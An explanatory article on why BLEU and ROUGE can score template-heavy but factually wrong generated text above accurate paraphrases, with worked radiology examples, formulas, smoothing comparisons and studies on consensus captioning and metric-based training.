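# Why BLEU and ROUGE can reward template wording over relevant content in generated text

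## What BLEU and ROUGE measure

BLEU and ROUGE automatically score generated text by counting the words and phrases it shares with a text a person wrote for the same case. When the human-written texts use the same stock phrasing across many cases, a generated text that copies the phrasing but gets the facts wrong can outscore one that gets the facts right in other words.

BLEU and ROUGE compare a system's text, called the candidate, with a reference text that a person wrote for the same input. The input might be a sentence in Chinese, a news article or a medical image. Each metric returns a number between 0 and 1, which papers often multiply by 100. Suppose the input is a scan of a knee and the reference reads "The scan shows a small tear in the left knee." One system writes "The scan shows a small tear in the right knee." Another writes "Minor tear, left knee." A surgeon would want the second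 text, but the first has nine of the reference's ten words and the second has three.

Most of that reference is template, meaning wording that recurs almost unchanged across many texts of one kind. A programmer may have written it into the system, or a model may have learned it from examples. Hundreds of reports from the same clinic may begin "The scan shows a". The content words vary from case to case and carry what is specific to the input: here "small", "tear", "left" and, if the clinic also scans shoulders, "knee". Semantic relevance is how far a text says what is true and needed about its input. The first candidate does badly on it because it points the surgeon to the wrong leg. People who grade translations often judge a similar quality called adequacy. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao, 2020) gives its usual definition as the amount of meaning in the source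 or the reference translation that the new translation also expresses. Semantic relevance is stricter in one respect, because it is always judged against the input, while adequacy may be judged against a reference that is incomplete or wrong.

A person could judge the two knee reports in seconds, but a research group that tests several versions of a system every week, each on thousands of inputs, cannot have a person judge every output. Celikyilmaz and colleagues note that human evaluation takes time and money to design and run, and that repeating it does not always give the same results. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, add that developers want to check each small change as they make it, which is hardly practical with manual grading. With an automatic metric, the group pays for the references once and can then score any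 number of candidates against them at almost no cost.

### BLEU

Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM published BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", in 2002. Its basic quantity is n-gram precision. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and precision is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference:

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{C}\sum_{g \in C} \min\big(\text{count}_C(g),\ \max_j \text{count}_{R_j}(g)\big)}{\sum_{C}\sum_{g \in C} \text{count}_C(g)}$$

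Here *C* runs over all the candidates in the test set, *g* over the different n-grams in a candidate, and the *R<sub>j</sub>* are the references for that candidate. The denominator counts every n-gram the system produced. The numerator counts those that match a reference, but counts each n-gram in a candidate at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference. This limit is called clipping. Without it, a candidate that repeats "the" seven times would have perfect word precision against any reference that contains "the". If the reference contains "the" twice, clipping reduces the precision to 2/7.

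BLEU computes this precision for single words and for runs of two, three and four words, and combines the four values:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{4} \tfrac{1}{4}\log p_n\Big), \qquad BP = \min\big(1,\ e^{\,1-r/c}\big)$$

The exponential of the averaged logarithms is the geometric mean of the four precisions, which is the fourth root of their product. One low precision reduces the geometric mean more than it would an ordinary average, and a single zero makes the whole score zero. The longer n-grams reward word order, since the right words in a scrambled order produce few matching four-word sequences.

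The factor *BP* is the brevity penalty. Precision alone would favour a system that wrote only two or three words likely to match the reference. BLEU therefore compares the total length of the candidates, *c*, with the total length of the references, *r*, counting only the reference closest in length to each candidate. If *c* is 90% of *r*, the score falls by about a tenth. Recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that the candidate covers, would be the natural way to penalise short output. But recall is hard to define when several references express the same thing in different words, so Callison-Burch and colleagues describe the brevity penalty as a stopgap.

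They also work through an example, a machine translation of a news sentence about a man's transfer to Miami by plane, with four human translations as references. The candidate has 18 words, counting punctuation marks, and 15 of them match. Two of the misses are "when" and "taken", which no reference contains. The third is the candidate's second comma, which clipping discards because no reference has more than one. Ten of the 17 two-word runs match, as do five of the 16 three-word runs and three of the 15 four-word runs. The precisions are therefore 0.83, 0.59, 0.31 and 0.20, with a geometric mean of 0.42. One of the references is also 18 words long, so the brevity penalty is 1 and the BLEU score is 0.42.

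The sums over *C* in the first formula mean that BLEU adds up the matches over the whole test set before dividing, so it is not an average of sentence scores. A test set of a thousand sentences will almost certainly contain some matching four-word runs, but a single short sentence may well have none, and then its BLEU score is zero however good the translation. Programs that score single sentences avoid this by adding small amounts to the counts, which is called smoothing, and different programs do it in different ways.

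### ROUGE

Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE, "Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation", in 2004 as a family of scores for summaries. The simplest member, ROUGE-N, counts matching n-grams much as BLEU does but divides by the number of n-grams in the reference:

$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\sum_{R}\sum_{g \in R} \min\big(\text{count}_C(g),\ \text{count}_R(g)\big)}{\sum_{R}\sum_{g \in R} \text{count}_R(g)}$$

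ROUGE-N measures recall, the share of n-grams in the human-written summary that also appear in the candidate. ROUGE-1 uses single words and ROUGE-2 uses pairs of consecutive words. Recall suits summaries because the main concern is that the system has left out something a person thought worth keeping. With several references, the formula sums over all of them, so an n-gram that many summarisers chose counts more than one chosen by a single summariser. Lin saw this as a merit, arguing that a good summary should resemble the consensus.

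Recall has the opposite weakness to precision, because a candidate can raise it by being longer. Researchers now usually report F1, the harmonic mean of precision *P* and recall *R*, or 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only when both are high. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), the F1 scores of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L are the most common configuration, although no experiment motivated the choice. Lin had tested ROUGE on data from the Document Understanding Conferences, an evaluation series that used recall and a different set of ROUGE variants from 2005 onwards.

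ROUGE-L drops fixed-length n-grams in favour of the longest common subsequence, or LCS: the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the length of each text gives a recall and a precision:

$$R_{L} = \frac{\text{LCS}(C,R)}{|R|}, \qquad P_{L} = \frac{\text{LCS}(C,R)}{|C|}, \qquad F1_{L} = \frac{2\,P_{L}R_{L}}{P_{L}+R_{L}}$$

Lin's own version has a parameter for weighting recall above precision, and weighting them equally gives F1. For multi-sentence summaries, Lin matched sentence by sentence and pooled the matched words.

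The ROUGE variants give different scores to a third candidate for the knee report, "In the left knee the scan shows a tear." It drops only the word "small" and changes the order, so a reader would say it means nearly the same as the reference. All nine of its words occur in the ten-word reference, so its ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.95. Six of its eight word pairs match, out of nine in the reference, which gives a ROUGE-2 F1 of 0.71. The longest common subsequence is only five words, "the scan shows a tear", because "in the left knee" comes before the verb instead of after it. ROUGE-L F1 is therefore 0.53.

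### What the formulas leave out

These formulas use only the candidate and the reference, not the input. If someone replaced the scan of the left knee with a scan of a healthy shoulder but kept the same candidate and reference, the scores would not change. If the scan showed a cyst that the reference did not mention, a candidate that correctly reported the cyst would lose precision for it. A score can reflect a candidate's accuracy about the input only where the reference states the same facts in similar wording.

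Both metrics match words by spelling, not meaning, so "minor" gets no credit where the reference has "small". Callison-Burch and colleagues point out that BLEU handles synonyms and paraphrases only if one of the references happens to use them. Words without a match are interchangeable. In the Miami sentence, "when" and "taken" could be replaced with "black" and "helicopters" without changing the score. Word order also has only a limited effect. If a candidate of *k* words has *b* matching word pairs, cutting it wherever a pair fails to match gives *k* − *b* pieces, which can be shuffled without losing any matching n-gram. The Miami sentence falls into eight pieces, which gives 40,320 orderings, most of them gibberish, that score at least as high as the original. ROUGE-1 ignores word order entirely.

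The omission most relevant to templates is that neither metric weights words by importance. In the knee report, "left" counts as much as "the", and "scan shows" counts as much as "left knee". Callison-Burch and colleagues point out that BLEU therefore penalizes a translation no more for dropping a content-bearing word than for dropping a function word such as "of". (A wrong content word also breaks matches for the longer n-grams around it, which increases the penalty somewhat.) NIST, a variant of BLEU also from 2002, gives more weight to rarer n-grams because, as Celikyilmaz and colleagues explain, matching one is more informative. ROUGE has two partial remedies. It gives extra weight to n-grams that several references share, but this has no effect when there is only one reference. Lin's program can also ignore function words such as "the" and "in", but it still counts "scan" and "shows",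 which are template wording too.

### What the metrics were built for, and where they went

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for a limited purpose, which Reiter, in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, calls diagnostic evaluation. It gives developers of translation systems a quick way to "weed out bad ideas from good ideas". Many of BLEU's omissions are tolerable for this purpose because the competing systems translate the same sentences, several references allow for some variety of wording, and the score pools a whole test set, so chance matches and missed synonyms tend to cancel out. ROUGE was first used in a similar way, to compare summarisation systems working on the same news stories. Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, record that the designers of both metrics first tested them at system level, comparing the average scores of whole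 systems. Comparing the scores of single texts, at segment level, requires a more reliable metric because there is nothing to average over.

Even in its original setting, the score is a proxy for quality. Reiter compares it to a surrogate endpoint in medicine, such as when researchers judge an AIDS drug by the amount of virus in the blood rather than by whether patients live longer. A surrogate is sound if it correlates with the outcome it replaces, and researchers have to check that correlation for each new use.

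By 2010, according to *NLG Evaluation* (2026), reviewers and readers expected BLEU in a translation paper and ROUGE in a summarisation paper. Celikyilmaz and colleagues list later applications of BLEU to summaries, image captions and conversation, and of ROUGE to translation, captions and question generation. *A global analysis of metrics used for measuring performance* (2022) found that in 80.2% of the cases where benchmarks reported BLEU, they reported no other metric. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* found that every summarisation paper introducing a new model at the main computational linguistics conferences in 2021 used ROUGE, and 69% used only ROUGE.

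Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, reviewed 102 papers from 2023 that evaluated text generation systems. Of the 634 uses of automatic metrics they counted, 95 were of BLEU and 92 of ROUGE, more than for any other metric family. Overlap metrics, which score the words or n-grams a candidate text shares with a reference, made up 75% of metric uses in question generation and 61.6% in data-to-text generation, which turns tables or records into prose. The papers gave no reason for about 77% of metric uses, and for another 10% the reason was that earlier work had done the same. Schmidtová and colleagues suggest that the reliance on overlap metrics may date from when systems wrote narrow kinds of text, such as weather forecasts, for which a fixed set of references could cover most acceptable outputs. They ask researchers who use a metric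 outside its intended purpose to justify doing so.

Many of the newer tasks also have only one reference per input, because the references are texts that people had already written for other purposes, such as radiology reports and commit messages. BLEU accounts for different wording only through the use of several references. With one reference, a correct candidate gets credit only for the words it shares with that reference, and writers in these fields use the same words repeatedly.

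## How shared phrasing outweighs a wrong fact

A radiologist's reference for a chest scan might read "there is a small nodule in the left upper lobe". Candidate A reads "there is a small effusion in the left lower lobe", which names the wrong lobe and the wrong finding (an effusion is a collection of fluid, while a nodule is a small solid spot). Candidate B reads "left upper lobe contains one small nodule", which is right on both points. BLEU and ROUGE both score candidate A higher than candidate B.

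### Counting the matches

| | Candidate A (wrong) | Candidate B (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 8 of 10 | 5 of 7 |
| Matching two-word runs | 5 of 9 | 3 of 6 |
| Matching three-word runs | 3 of 8 | 1 of 5 |
| Matching four-word runs | 1 of 7 | 0 of 4 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 0.65 |
| BLEU | 0.39 | 0 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.80 | 0.35 |

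Two of candidate A's words, "effusion" and "lower", are missing from the reference. The matching two-word runs are "there is", "is a", "a small", "in the" and "the left". The matching three-word runs are "there is a", "is a small" and "in the left", and the only matching four-word run is "there is a small". The precisions for one- to four-word runs multiply to 0.024. Both texts have ten words, so there is no brevity penalty, and BLEU is the fourth root of that product, 0.39. ROUGE-1 precision and recall are both 8/10. The eight matching words are in the same order in both texts, so ROUGE-L is also 0.80.

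Candidate B has two words that the reference lacks, "contains" and "one". Its matching word pairs are "left upper", "upper lobe" and "small nodule", and its longest matching run is "left upper lobe". With no four-word match, the geometric mean is zero, and so is BLEU. ROUGE-1 precision is 5/7 and recall is 5/10, for an F1 of 0.59. ROUGE-L is lower because candidate B names the lobe before the nodule and the reference names it after, so the longest common subsequence is only three words, "left upper lobe".

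Even a fragment of the template can score higher than candidate B. The text "there is a small" reports no finding, but it has perfect precision for runs of every length. Only the brevity penalty lowers its BLEU score, and that penalty is severe because the text has four words and the reference has ten. Its BLEU score is 0.22, and its ROUGE-L F1 is 0.57, above candidate B's 0.35.

### What a wrong word costs

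The same counting works for longer texts. Take a reference of *L* words and a candidate that copies it except for *k* words, where the substitutes occur nowhere in the reference. The candidate has *L* − *n* + 1 n-grams, and every n-gram that contains a wrong word fails to match. A word in the middle of the text belongs to *n* of them, because it can stand in any of the *n* positions. If the wrong words are far enough apart that no n-gram contains two of them, the precision is

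$$p_n = 1 - \frac{kn}{L-n+1}$$

For BLEU's four-word runs, this requires at least three correct words between any two wrong ones, before the first and after the last. (In the ten-word example, "lower" is the second-last word and spoils only two four-word runs instead of four.)

Suppose the radiologist's report continues with 40 words of stock phrases about the heart and ribs, and candidate A copies them all but still has the wrong finding in the wrong place. *L* is now 50 and *k* is still 2, so the precisions are 48/50, 45/49, 42/48 and 39/47. BLEU rises from 0.39 to 0.89, and ROUGE-1 from 0.80 to 0.96.

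| Words in the text | BLEU with two wrong words | ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 200 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

A wrong word lowers the score less as the text gets longer. It breaks at most ten n-gram matches (the word itself, two pairs, three three-word runs and four four-word runs), while every additional stock word the candidate copies adds matches. For a long text of *L* words with *k* wrong, the BLEU score is close to 1 − 2.5*k*/*L*, where 2.5 is the average of the four n-gram lengths, and ROUGE-1 is exactly 1 − *k*/*L*. A 250-word report with one wrong word would thus have a BLEU score of about 0.99, whichever word was wrong.

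Adjacent errors lower the score even less, because they spoil some of the same n-grams. Writing "right lower" for "left upper" in the middle of a 50-word report gives a BLEU score of 0.93, compared with 0.89 for two errors far apart. In a medical report, though, two adjacent mistakes about the site are hardly less serious than two separate ones.

The formula has no term for what the wrong word means. Three versions of the nodule sentence, each with one word changed, show the consequence:

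- "there is **no** small nodule in the left upper lobe"
- "there is a small nodule in the **right** upper lobe"
- "there is **one** small nodule in the left upper lobe"

The negation denies the finding and the change of side puts it in the wrong lung, while replacing "a" with "one" changes nothing important. All three versions have precisions of 9/10, 7/9, 5/8 and 4/7 for sequences of one to four words, so they all have a BLEU score of 0.71 and a ROUGE-1 score of 0.90.

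Kané, Kocyigit and colleagues (2019) make the same point about summaries in *Towards Neural Similarity Evaluators*. Adding a few negation terms to a reference reverses its meaning but leaves its BLEU and ROUGE scores high. They also took 300 sentences from a collection that pairs each sentence with others that follow from it, contradict it or do neither, and checked whether the metrics ranked the pairs in that order. The rank correlation was 0.22 for BLEU and 0.26 for ROUGE, where 1 is perfect. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) found in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* that metrics built on neural language models can also give too little weight to a "not".

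A sentence that gets a name wrong can still score well on BLEU. In *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021) change "Cameron is the director of Titanic" to "Kate is the director of Titanic", and the false sentence scores 0.76 against the true one. The wrong name falsifies the sentence's only fact, but because it is the first word, it changes only one n-gram of each length. Sai and colleagues designed 34 kinds of change, each meant to damage one quality, such as factual correctness or fluency, and asked people how far each should lower a text's score. They then tested 25 automatic metrics and found that, for several kinds of change, the metrics' scores did not match people's judgments.

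### Common words count as much as rare ones

A wrong word is cheap partly because every matching word earns the same credit. The effect is easiest to see in ROUGE-1 recall. Let *t* be the share of the reference's words that belong to the template, *T* the share of those template words that the candidate reproduces, and *C* the share of the content words that it reproduces. Then

$$\text{ROUGE-1 recall} = t\,T + (1-t)\,C$$

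In the nodule sentence, six of the ten words are template ("there", "is", "a", "in", "the" and "lobe"), so *t* is 0.6. The other four, "small", "nodule", "left" and "upper", are content. Candidate A has all the template words and half the content words, so its recall is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. Candidate B has one template word and all the content words, so its recall is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. Counting only content words would reverse the order, with candidate B at 1 and candidate A at 0.5.

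The equation also gives the point at which a text with no correct content can win. A candidate with the complete template and none of the content words has a recall of *t*. Compare it with a candidate that has every content word and a fraction *q* of the template, whose recall is (1 − *t*) + *qt*. The empty text scores higher whenever

$$t > \frac{1}{2-q}$$

If the accurate candidate uses none of the template, the empty candidate has higher recall when more than half of the reference is template. This threshold rises to two-thirds if the accurate candidate uses half of the template. In that case, if the reference is 80% template, the empty candidate would have a recall of 0.8 and the accurate one 0.6.

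Longer n-grams give template wording even more weight relative to content. A shared run of *m* words contains *m* − *n* + 1 n-grams of length *n*, so a stock phrase of 12 words provides nine four-word matches. Content phrases are often only two or three words long, like "small nodule" or "left upper lobe". A correct phrase that short counts towards a four-word match only if the words around it match too, as when the candidate and the reference use the same stock sentence.

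Haque, Eberhart and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization*, describe the same problem in short descriptions of program code. Replacing "delete" with "add" reverses a description's meaning, while replacing it with "remove" preserves the meaning, but an overlap metric counts either change as one missed word. They paid thirty professional programmers to judge 210 machine-written descriptions of Java methods and rate how similar each was to its reference. BLEU's correlation with those ratings was among the lowest of the metrics they compared. Weighting all words equally is probably only part of the reason, since BLEU also gives no credit for synonyms.

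### The geometric mean and short paraphrases

A candidate that opens with four consecutive words of the template avoids the BLEU score of zero that candidate B received. An accurate paraphrase often scores zero, particularly if it is short, because a short text has few four-word runs that could match the reference.

Smoothing removes the zero, but the size of the replacement is a matter of convention. In the simplest method that Chen and Cherry (2014), in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*, describe, a small constant such as 0.1 replaces a count of zero. The official program of NIST, the American standards agency, uses 1/2 for the first n-gram length with no match, 1/4 for the next and so on. Another common method adds one to both the matches and the totals for runs of two or more words. For the two nodule candidates the results are:

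| Smoothing | Candidate A (wrong) | Candidate B (right) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0 |
| 0.1 in place of zero | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| NIST program | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Add one | 0.48 | 0.26 |

Candidate A stays ahead of candidate B under every smoothing method. Under the first three, candidate B also scores below the fragment "there is a small", which stays at 0.22 because it has no zeros to smooth. Brevity explains only part of candidate B's low score. Without BLEU's brevity penalty, add-one smoothing would give it 0.41, still less than candidate A's 0.48.

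Smoothing does generally make sentence scores more useful. Chen and Cherry compared seven methods on machine translations that people had ranked in pairs. For translations into English, unsmoothed BLEU matched the human choice in about 58% of pairs, and the best smoothing method matched it in about 62%. Random guessing would match it in 50%. The improvement is small, and smoothing only changes how BLEU treats missing matches, so it doesn't give "nodule" more weight than "there".

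The choice of method also makes published scores hard to compare. In *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) examined six versions of BLEU that researchers had used to score descriptions of code. Some score single sentences and one pools the whole test set, and they smooth in different ways or not at all. The versions gave quite different scores to the same generated descriptions. Five people with programming experience rated 300 of the descriptions for similarity to their references, and a smoothed sentence-level version matched their ratings best.

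A more direct remedy is to drop the geometric mean. In *BLEU Deconstructed*, Song, Cohn and Specia (2013) varied BLEU one component at a time and compared the results with human rankings of 10,278 pairs of translated sentences. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs the metric ranked as people did minus the share it ranked the other way. Standard BLEU with add-one smoothing had a tau of 0.21. Replacing the geometric mean with an ordinary average raised it to 0.23, or 0.24 without smoothing. The best result, 0.27, came from single-word recall alone, which is practically the same as ROUGE-1 recall. The differences almost disappeared on whole test sets.

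For single sentences, then, the longer n-grams did more harm than good. But candidate B still scores lower than candidate A with either change. With an ordinary average of the precisions and the usual brevity penalty, candidate A scores 0.47 and candidate B 0.23. On single-word recall, they score 0.80 and 0.50. The geometric mean increases the penalty for paraphrase, but the word counts alone already favor the template.

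### Pooled counts and long formulaic texts

Pooling the matches over a whole test set avoids most of these zeros, but it gives long texts more influence. Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, show why with a simplified BLEU that has only one n-gram length and no brevity penalty. If text *i* has *w<sub>i</sub>* n-grams, of which *m<sub>i</sub>* match, and the test set has *w* n-grams in total, then

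$$\frac{\sum_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i} = \sum_i \frac{w_i}{w}\cdot\frac{m_i}{w_i}$$

The pooled score averages the individual scores, weighting each text by its length. ROUGE programs usually average the sentence scores directly, which gives every text the same weight, so the problem mainly concerns BLEU.

A test set might contain five long reports of 100 words, mostly template, and five short notes of ten words, mostly content. If a system matches 90 words in each report and three in each note, its pooled word precision is 465/550, or 0.85, while the average of the ten texts' individual precisions is 0.60. Making every short note perfect would raise the pooled precision by 0.06 and the average by 0.35. Matching seven more stock words in each long report would raise the pooled precision by the same 0.06, but the average by less than 0.04. The pooled score therefore gives a team no reason to prefer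 fixing the short notes, even though that matters more to readers.

Cavalin and colleagues also report that averaging sentence scores raised BLEU's correlation with one set of human scores from 0.43 to 0.78 on translations from a 2023 evaluation campaign. They also computed pooled BLEU on 1,000 random resamples of each test set and averaged the results, which should have stayed close to ordinary pooled BLEU. Across 492 system outputs, the two correlated at only 0.53, which suggests an error somewhere in the computation. The reported improvement therefore deserves caution, but the algebra does not depend on it.

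The brevity penalty can also let easy texts compensate for hard ones, because it compares total lengths. A system can write too much for one text and too little for another without a penalty. Chiang, DeNeefe and colleagues encountered this when translating Arabic news and weblogs into English, as they describe in *Decomposability of Translation Metrics for Improved Evaluation and Efficient Algorithms*. They trained one system for each genre and a third on a mixture. Each specialised system beat the mixed one on its own genre, but on the combined test set the mixed system scored a full BLEU point higher, on the 100-point scale, than the two specialised systems together.

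The explanation was length. The news references had 1.3 to 1.37 English words for each Arabic word and the weblog references had 1.52, while the mixed system wrote about 1.35 for both. Compared with the specialists' output, a larger share of its words were in news, where they were more likely to match, and a smaller share were in the harder weblogs. In another experiment, Chiang and colleagues allowed a Chinese-to-English system to skip whole sentences. It left out 8–10% of its input with no significant fall in BLEU. They point out that add-one smoothing fixes neither problem. Their remedy was to count each candidate sentence as no longer than its reference when adding up lengths, so that extra words in one sentence could not make up for missing words in another. With this stricter penalty, skipping sentences lowered the score sharply.

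These experiments were on translation, not stock phrases, but the trade would be easiest with formulaic texts, because extra words are likely to match when the wording is predictable. A system could write those texts out in full and keep the unpredictable ones short, losing little on the pooled score.

### When the ranking is still right

When all candidates use the stock sentence, the one with the correct facts still scores highest. It is identical to the reference, so it scores 1, and the score falls as errors increase. For the nodule sentence, BLEU is 0.78 if only "lower" is wrong and 0.39 if "effusion" is wrong too. Overlap metrics can therefore work reasonably well for comparing versions of one system that all write in the same style, although they still cannot distinguish a serious error from a harmless synonym.

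BLEU and ROUGE can favor the wrong system when one follows the reference's wording more closely and another gets more of the facts right. In the 50-word report example, candidate A copies the 40 stock words but gives the wrong finding and the wrong lobe, and its BLEU score is 0.89. Suppose candidate B also copies the stock words and differs from the reference only in its first sentence, which is accurate but worded differently. Its score is 0.84, so accurately rewording one sentence lowers BLEU more than getting both of its main facts wrong.

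Shared phrasing may similarly outweigh relevant content in the BLEU and ROUGE scores of machine-written peer reviews of scientific papers, where section headings and stock phrases recur but the criticism should be specific to the paper. Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, compared several language models by how closely their reviews resembled those of human reviewers. An open model, Qwen3-30B, had higher BLEU and ROUGE scores than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with a ROUGE-L of 0.140 against 0.124. But GPT-5.2 scored higher, 0.95 to 0.79, when a neural model was used to estimate how well the texts corresponded in meaning, and Qwen3-30B more often cited papers that its own literature searches had not found. The meaning score is also automatic, so it is weaker evidence than a human judgement would be. The two kinds of score did not always conflict, since the system that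 Su and colleagues trained had the highest ROUGE-1 score and the second-highest meaning score.

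## Why the commonest wording is the safest output, and what training on the score does

A system has no access to the reference while it is writing. If an X-ray is unclear, several references are possible, some reporting a normal heart and others an enlarged one. The text with the highest expected score is the one that scores best on average over these possible references, each weighted by its probability:

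$$y^*(x) = \arg\max_y \sum_r P(r \mid x)\; m(y, r)$$

Here *x* is the input, *r* is a possible reference, *P*(*r* | *x*) is its probability given the input, and *m* is the metric. *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) gives this rule as the ideal way to choose an output. Nobody knows the true probabilities of the human references, so in practice we have to use a model's probabilities instead.

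If the input gives no information about the reference, *P*(*r* | *x*) is the frequency of *r* in the whole corpus. The best-scoring output is then the same for every input. It is the text that overlaps most, on average, with the references in the corpus. The weaker the evidence in the input, the closer the best-scoring output comes to this text.

### An example with two sentences

Suppose that 70% of the references for a set of chest X-rays read "the heart is normal in size" and 30% read "the heart is enlarged". The first sentence has six words, the second has four, and they share three, so each has a ROUGE-1 F1 of 2 × 3/(6 + 4) = 0.6 against the other. The first system in the table is a constant baseline, which returns the same text for every input.

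| System | Correct reports | Enlarged hearts found | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes "the heart is normal in size" | 70% | 0% | 0.88 |
| Right 65% of the time in both groups | 65% | 65% | 0.86 |
| Always right, in the reference's words | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Always right, but writes "normal heart size" or "enlarged heart" | 100% | 100% | 0.67 |

The baseline never finds an enlarged heart, yet it scores higher than a system that finds 65% of them. Plain accuracy has the same base-rate problem and also ranks the baseline first, at 70% to 65%. Word overlap adds to the problem by giving a wrong sentence 0.6 instead of zero. For systems that use the reference's wording, ROUGE-1 here equals 0.6 + 0.4 × accuracy, so a perfect system's lead over the baseline shrinks from 30 points to 12. Differences in wording, which accuracy ignores, can easily outweigh this lead. The last system in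 the table makes no mistakes but still scores 0.21 less than the baseline.

The image also has to raise the probability of an enlarged heart above 50% before "enlarged" has a higher expected score than "normal". A doctor would want to know if an image raised it from 30% to 45%, but at 45% "normal" still has an expected score of 0.82 and "enlarged" only 0.78. The garbled sentence "The heart is normal in size enlarged", which contains every word of both sentences, has a higher expected score than either, at 0.83.

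### Choosing captions by consensus

*Exploring Nearest Neighbor Approaches for Image Captioning* (Devlin, Gupta and colleagues, 2015) describes a captioning system built on this principle. It used 82,783 training images, each with five human-written captions. For every new image, the system found the 90 most similar training images, pooled their captions and returned, unchanged, the one with the highest average BLEU against a large cluster of the others.

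These consensus captions had a BLEU score of 26.0 on the 100-point scale. A random caption from the most similar image scored only 11.2, so most of the gain came from choosing a caption that fits many images. Devlin and colleagues expected the chosen caption to be more generic when the similar images were more varied. Mentioning that a car is red improves a caption if the colour is right, but makes it much worse if the car is blue.

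A system that composed new captions scored slightly lower on BLEU, at 25.7, but people judged 34.0% of its captions to be at least as good as a human-written caption, compared with 27.6% of the consensus captions. Another version of the consensus system, which chose captions with a metric that gives rare phrases more weight, scored 27.9 on BLEU on the public test set, where human-written captions scored 21.7.

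*Language Models for Image Captioning* (2015), which used the same method, defends generic wording on the grounds that choosing by consensus "helps ensure incorrect information is not mentioned". If the system cannot determine a car's colour, "a car" is an accurate caption. But "the heart is normal in size" is a definite statement, and it is false for 30% of the patients in the example.

### Generic text from ordinary training

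Likelihood training, which most systems use, also leads to generic text, independently of BLEU or ROUGE. It adjusts a model to make the human-written texts in its training data as probable as possible. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) gave an early account of the effect on dialogue. Four stock replies, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of the output of a model trained on film subtitles, although only 0.45% of its training sentences contained "I don't know".

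A stock reply can be the most probable output partly because specific answers split the probability among themselves. "What is your name?" has thousands of possible answers, each of them rare, while "I don't know" can follow almost any question. A program that outputs the single most probable reply can therefore choose the stock one even when the specific answers are far more probable taken together. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) contrasts this rule, for translation, with choosing the text that has the highest expected score, meaning the best average score against all the probable texts. Stock phrases can do well under the first rule because people repeat them exactly, and under the second because they share words with many references.

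Li and colleagues left the training alone and changed how the program chose a reply. If *S* is the message and *T* the reply, the program maximised

$$\log p(T \mid S) - \lambda \log p(T)$$

The second term lowers the score of replies that are probable whatever the message, and *λ* sets by how much. BLEU rose from 1.28 to 1.74 on the subtitles. On Twitter, a related method raised it from 4.31 to 5.22, and people who compared 1,000 of the replies with the original model's preferred the new ones on average. (Their instructions were to favour the more specific reply.)

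BLEU gave generic replies low scores in this case because whoever assembled the Twitter test set had partly selected for interesting replies, so "I don't know" matched very little. When the references are mostly stock phrases, a model can become generic without its score falling. A team choosing between the first two heart systems by ROUGE-1 would keep the constant baseline, and a team whose CT model repeated one normal report for most patients might not notice from the score.

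*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an experiment that generated many summaries of each text and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score. As the number of candidates grew, the quality of the chosen summaries, as judged by people, peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when a model trained on human preferences selected them. ROUGE also became less informative as the systems improved. ROUGE scores matched people's preferences on about 57% of pairs of summaries from ordinary models, but on only about 50%, no better than chance, when the summaries came from a model trained with human feedback.

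### Using the score as a reward

Reinforcement learning builds the score into training itself. The model generates a text, a program scores it against the reference, and the training algorithm raises the probability of texts that score well. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) writes the quantity to maximise as

$$\sum_{i} \sum_{Y} P_\theta(Y \mid X_i)\; r(Y, Y_i^{*})$$

where *X<sub>i</sub>* is a source sentence, *Y<sub>i</sub>*\* its reference, *P<sub>θ</sub>* the model's probability for a translation *Y*, and *r* the score.

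Training on the score has a different optimum from training on likelihood. Suppose an X-ray gives no information about the size of the heart. Under likelihood training, the best model gives "normal" a probability of 70% and "enlarged" 30%, matching their frequencies in the references. With ROUGE-1 as the reward, a model that writes "normal" with probability *q* has an expected reward of 0.72 + 0.16*q*. This is highest when *q* is 1, so the best model under this reward never writes "enlarged" for such an image.

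Training on the score may strengthen the preference for common wording, because it can only reward texts that the model generates. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) points out that these are mostly texts the model already favoured. In its experiments, training concentrated probability on them further. *Switching to Discriminative Image Captioning by Relieving a Bottleneck of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that captioning models trained with reinforcement learning mainly used words that are common in human captions. But *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) found that BLEU gains did not depend on concentrating probability on texts the model already favoured, and that words with a low initial probability could become more likely.

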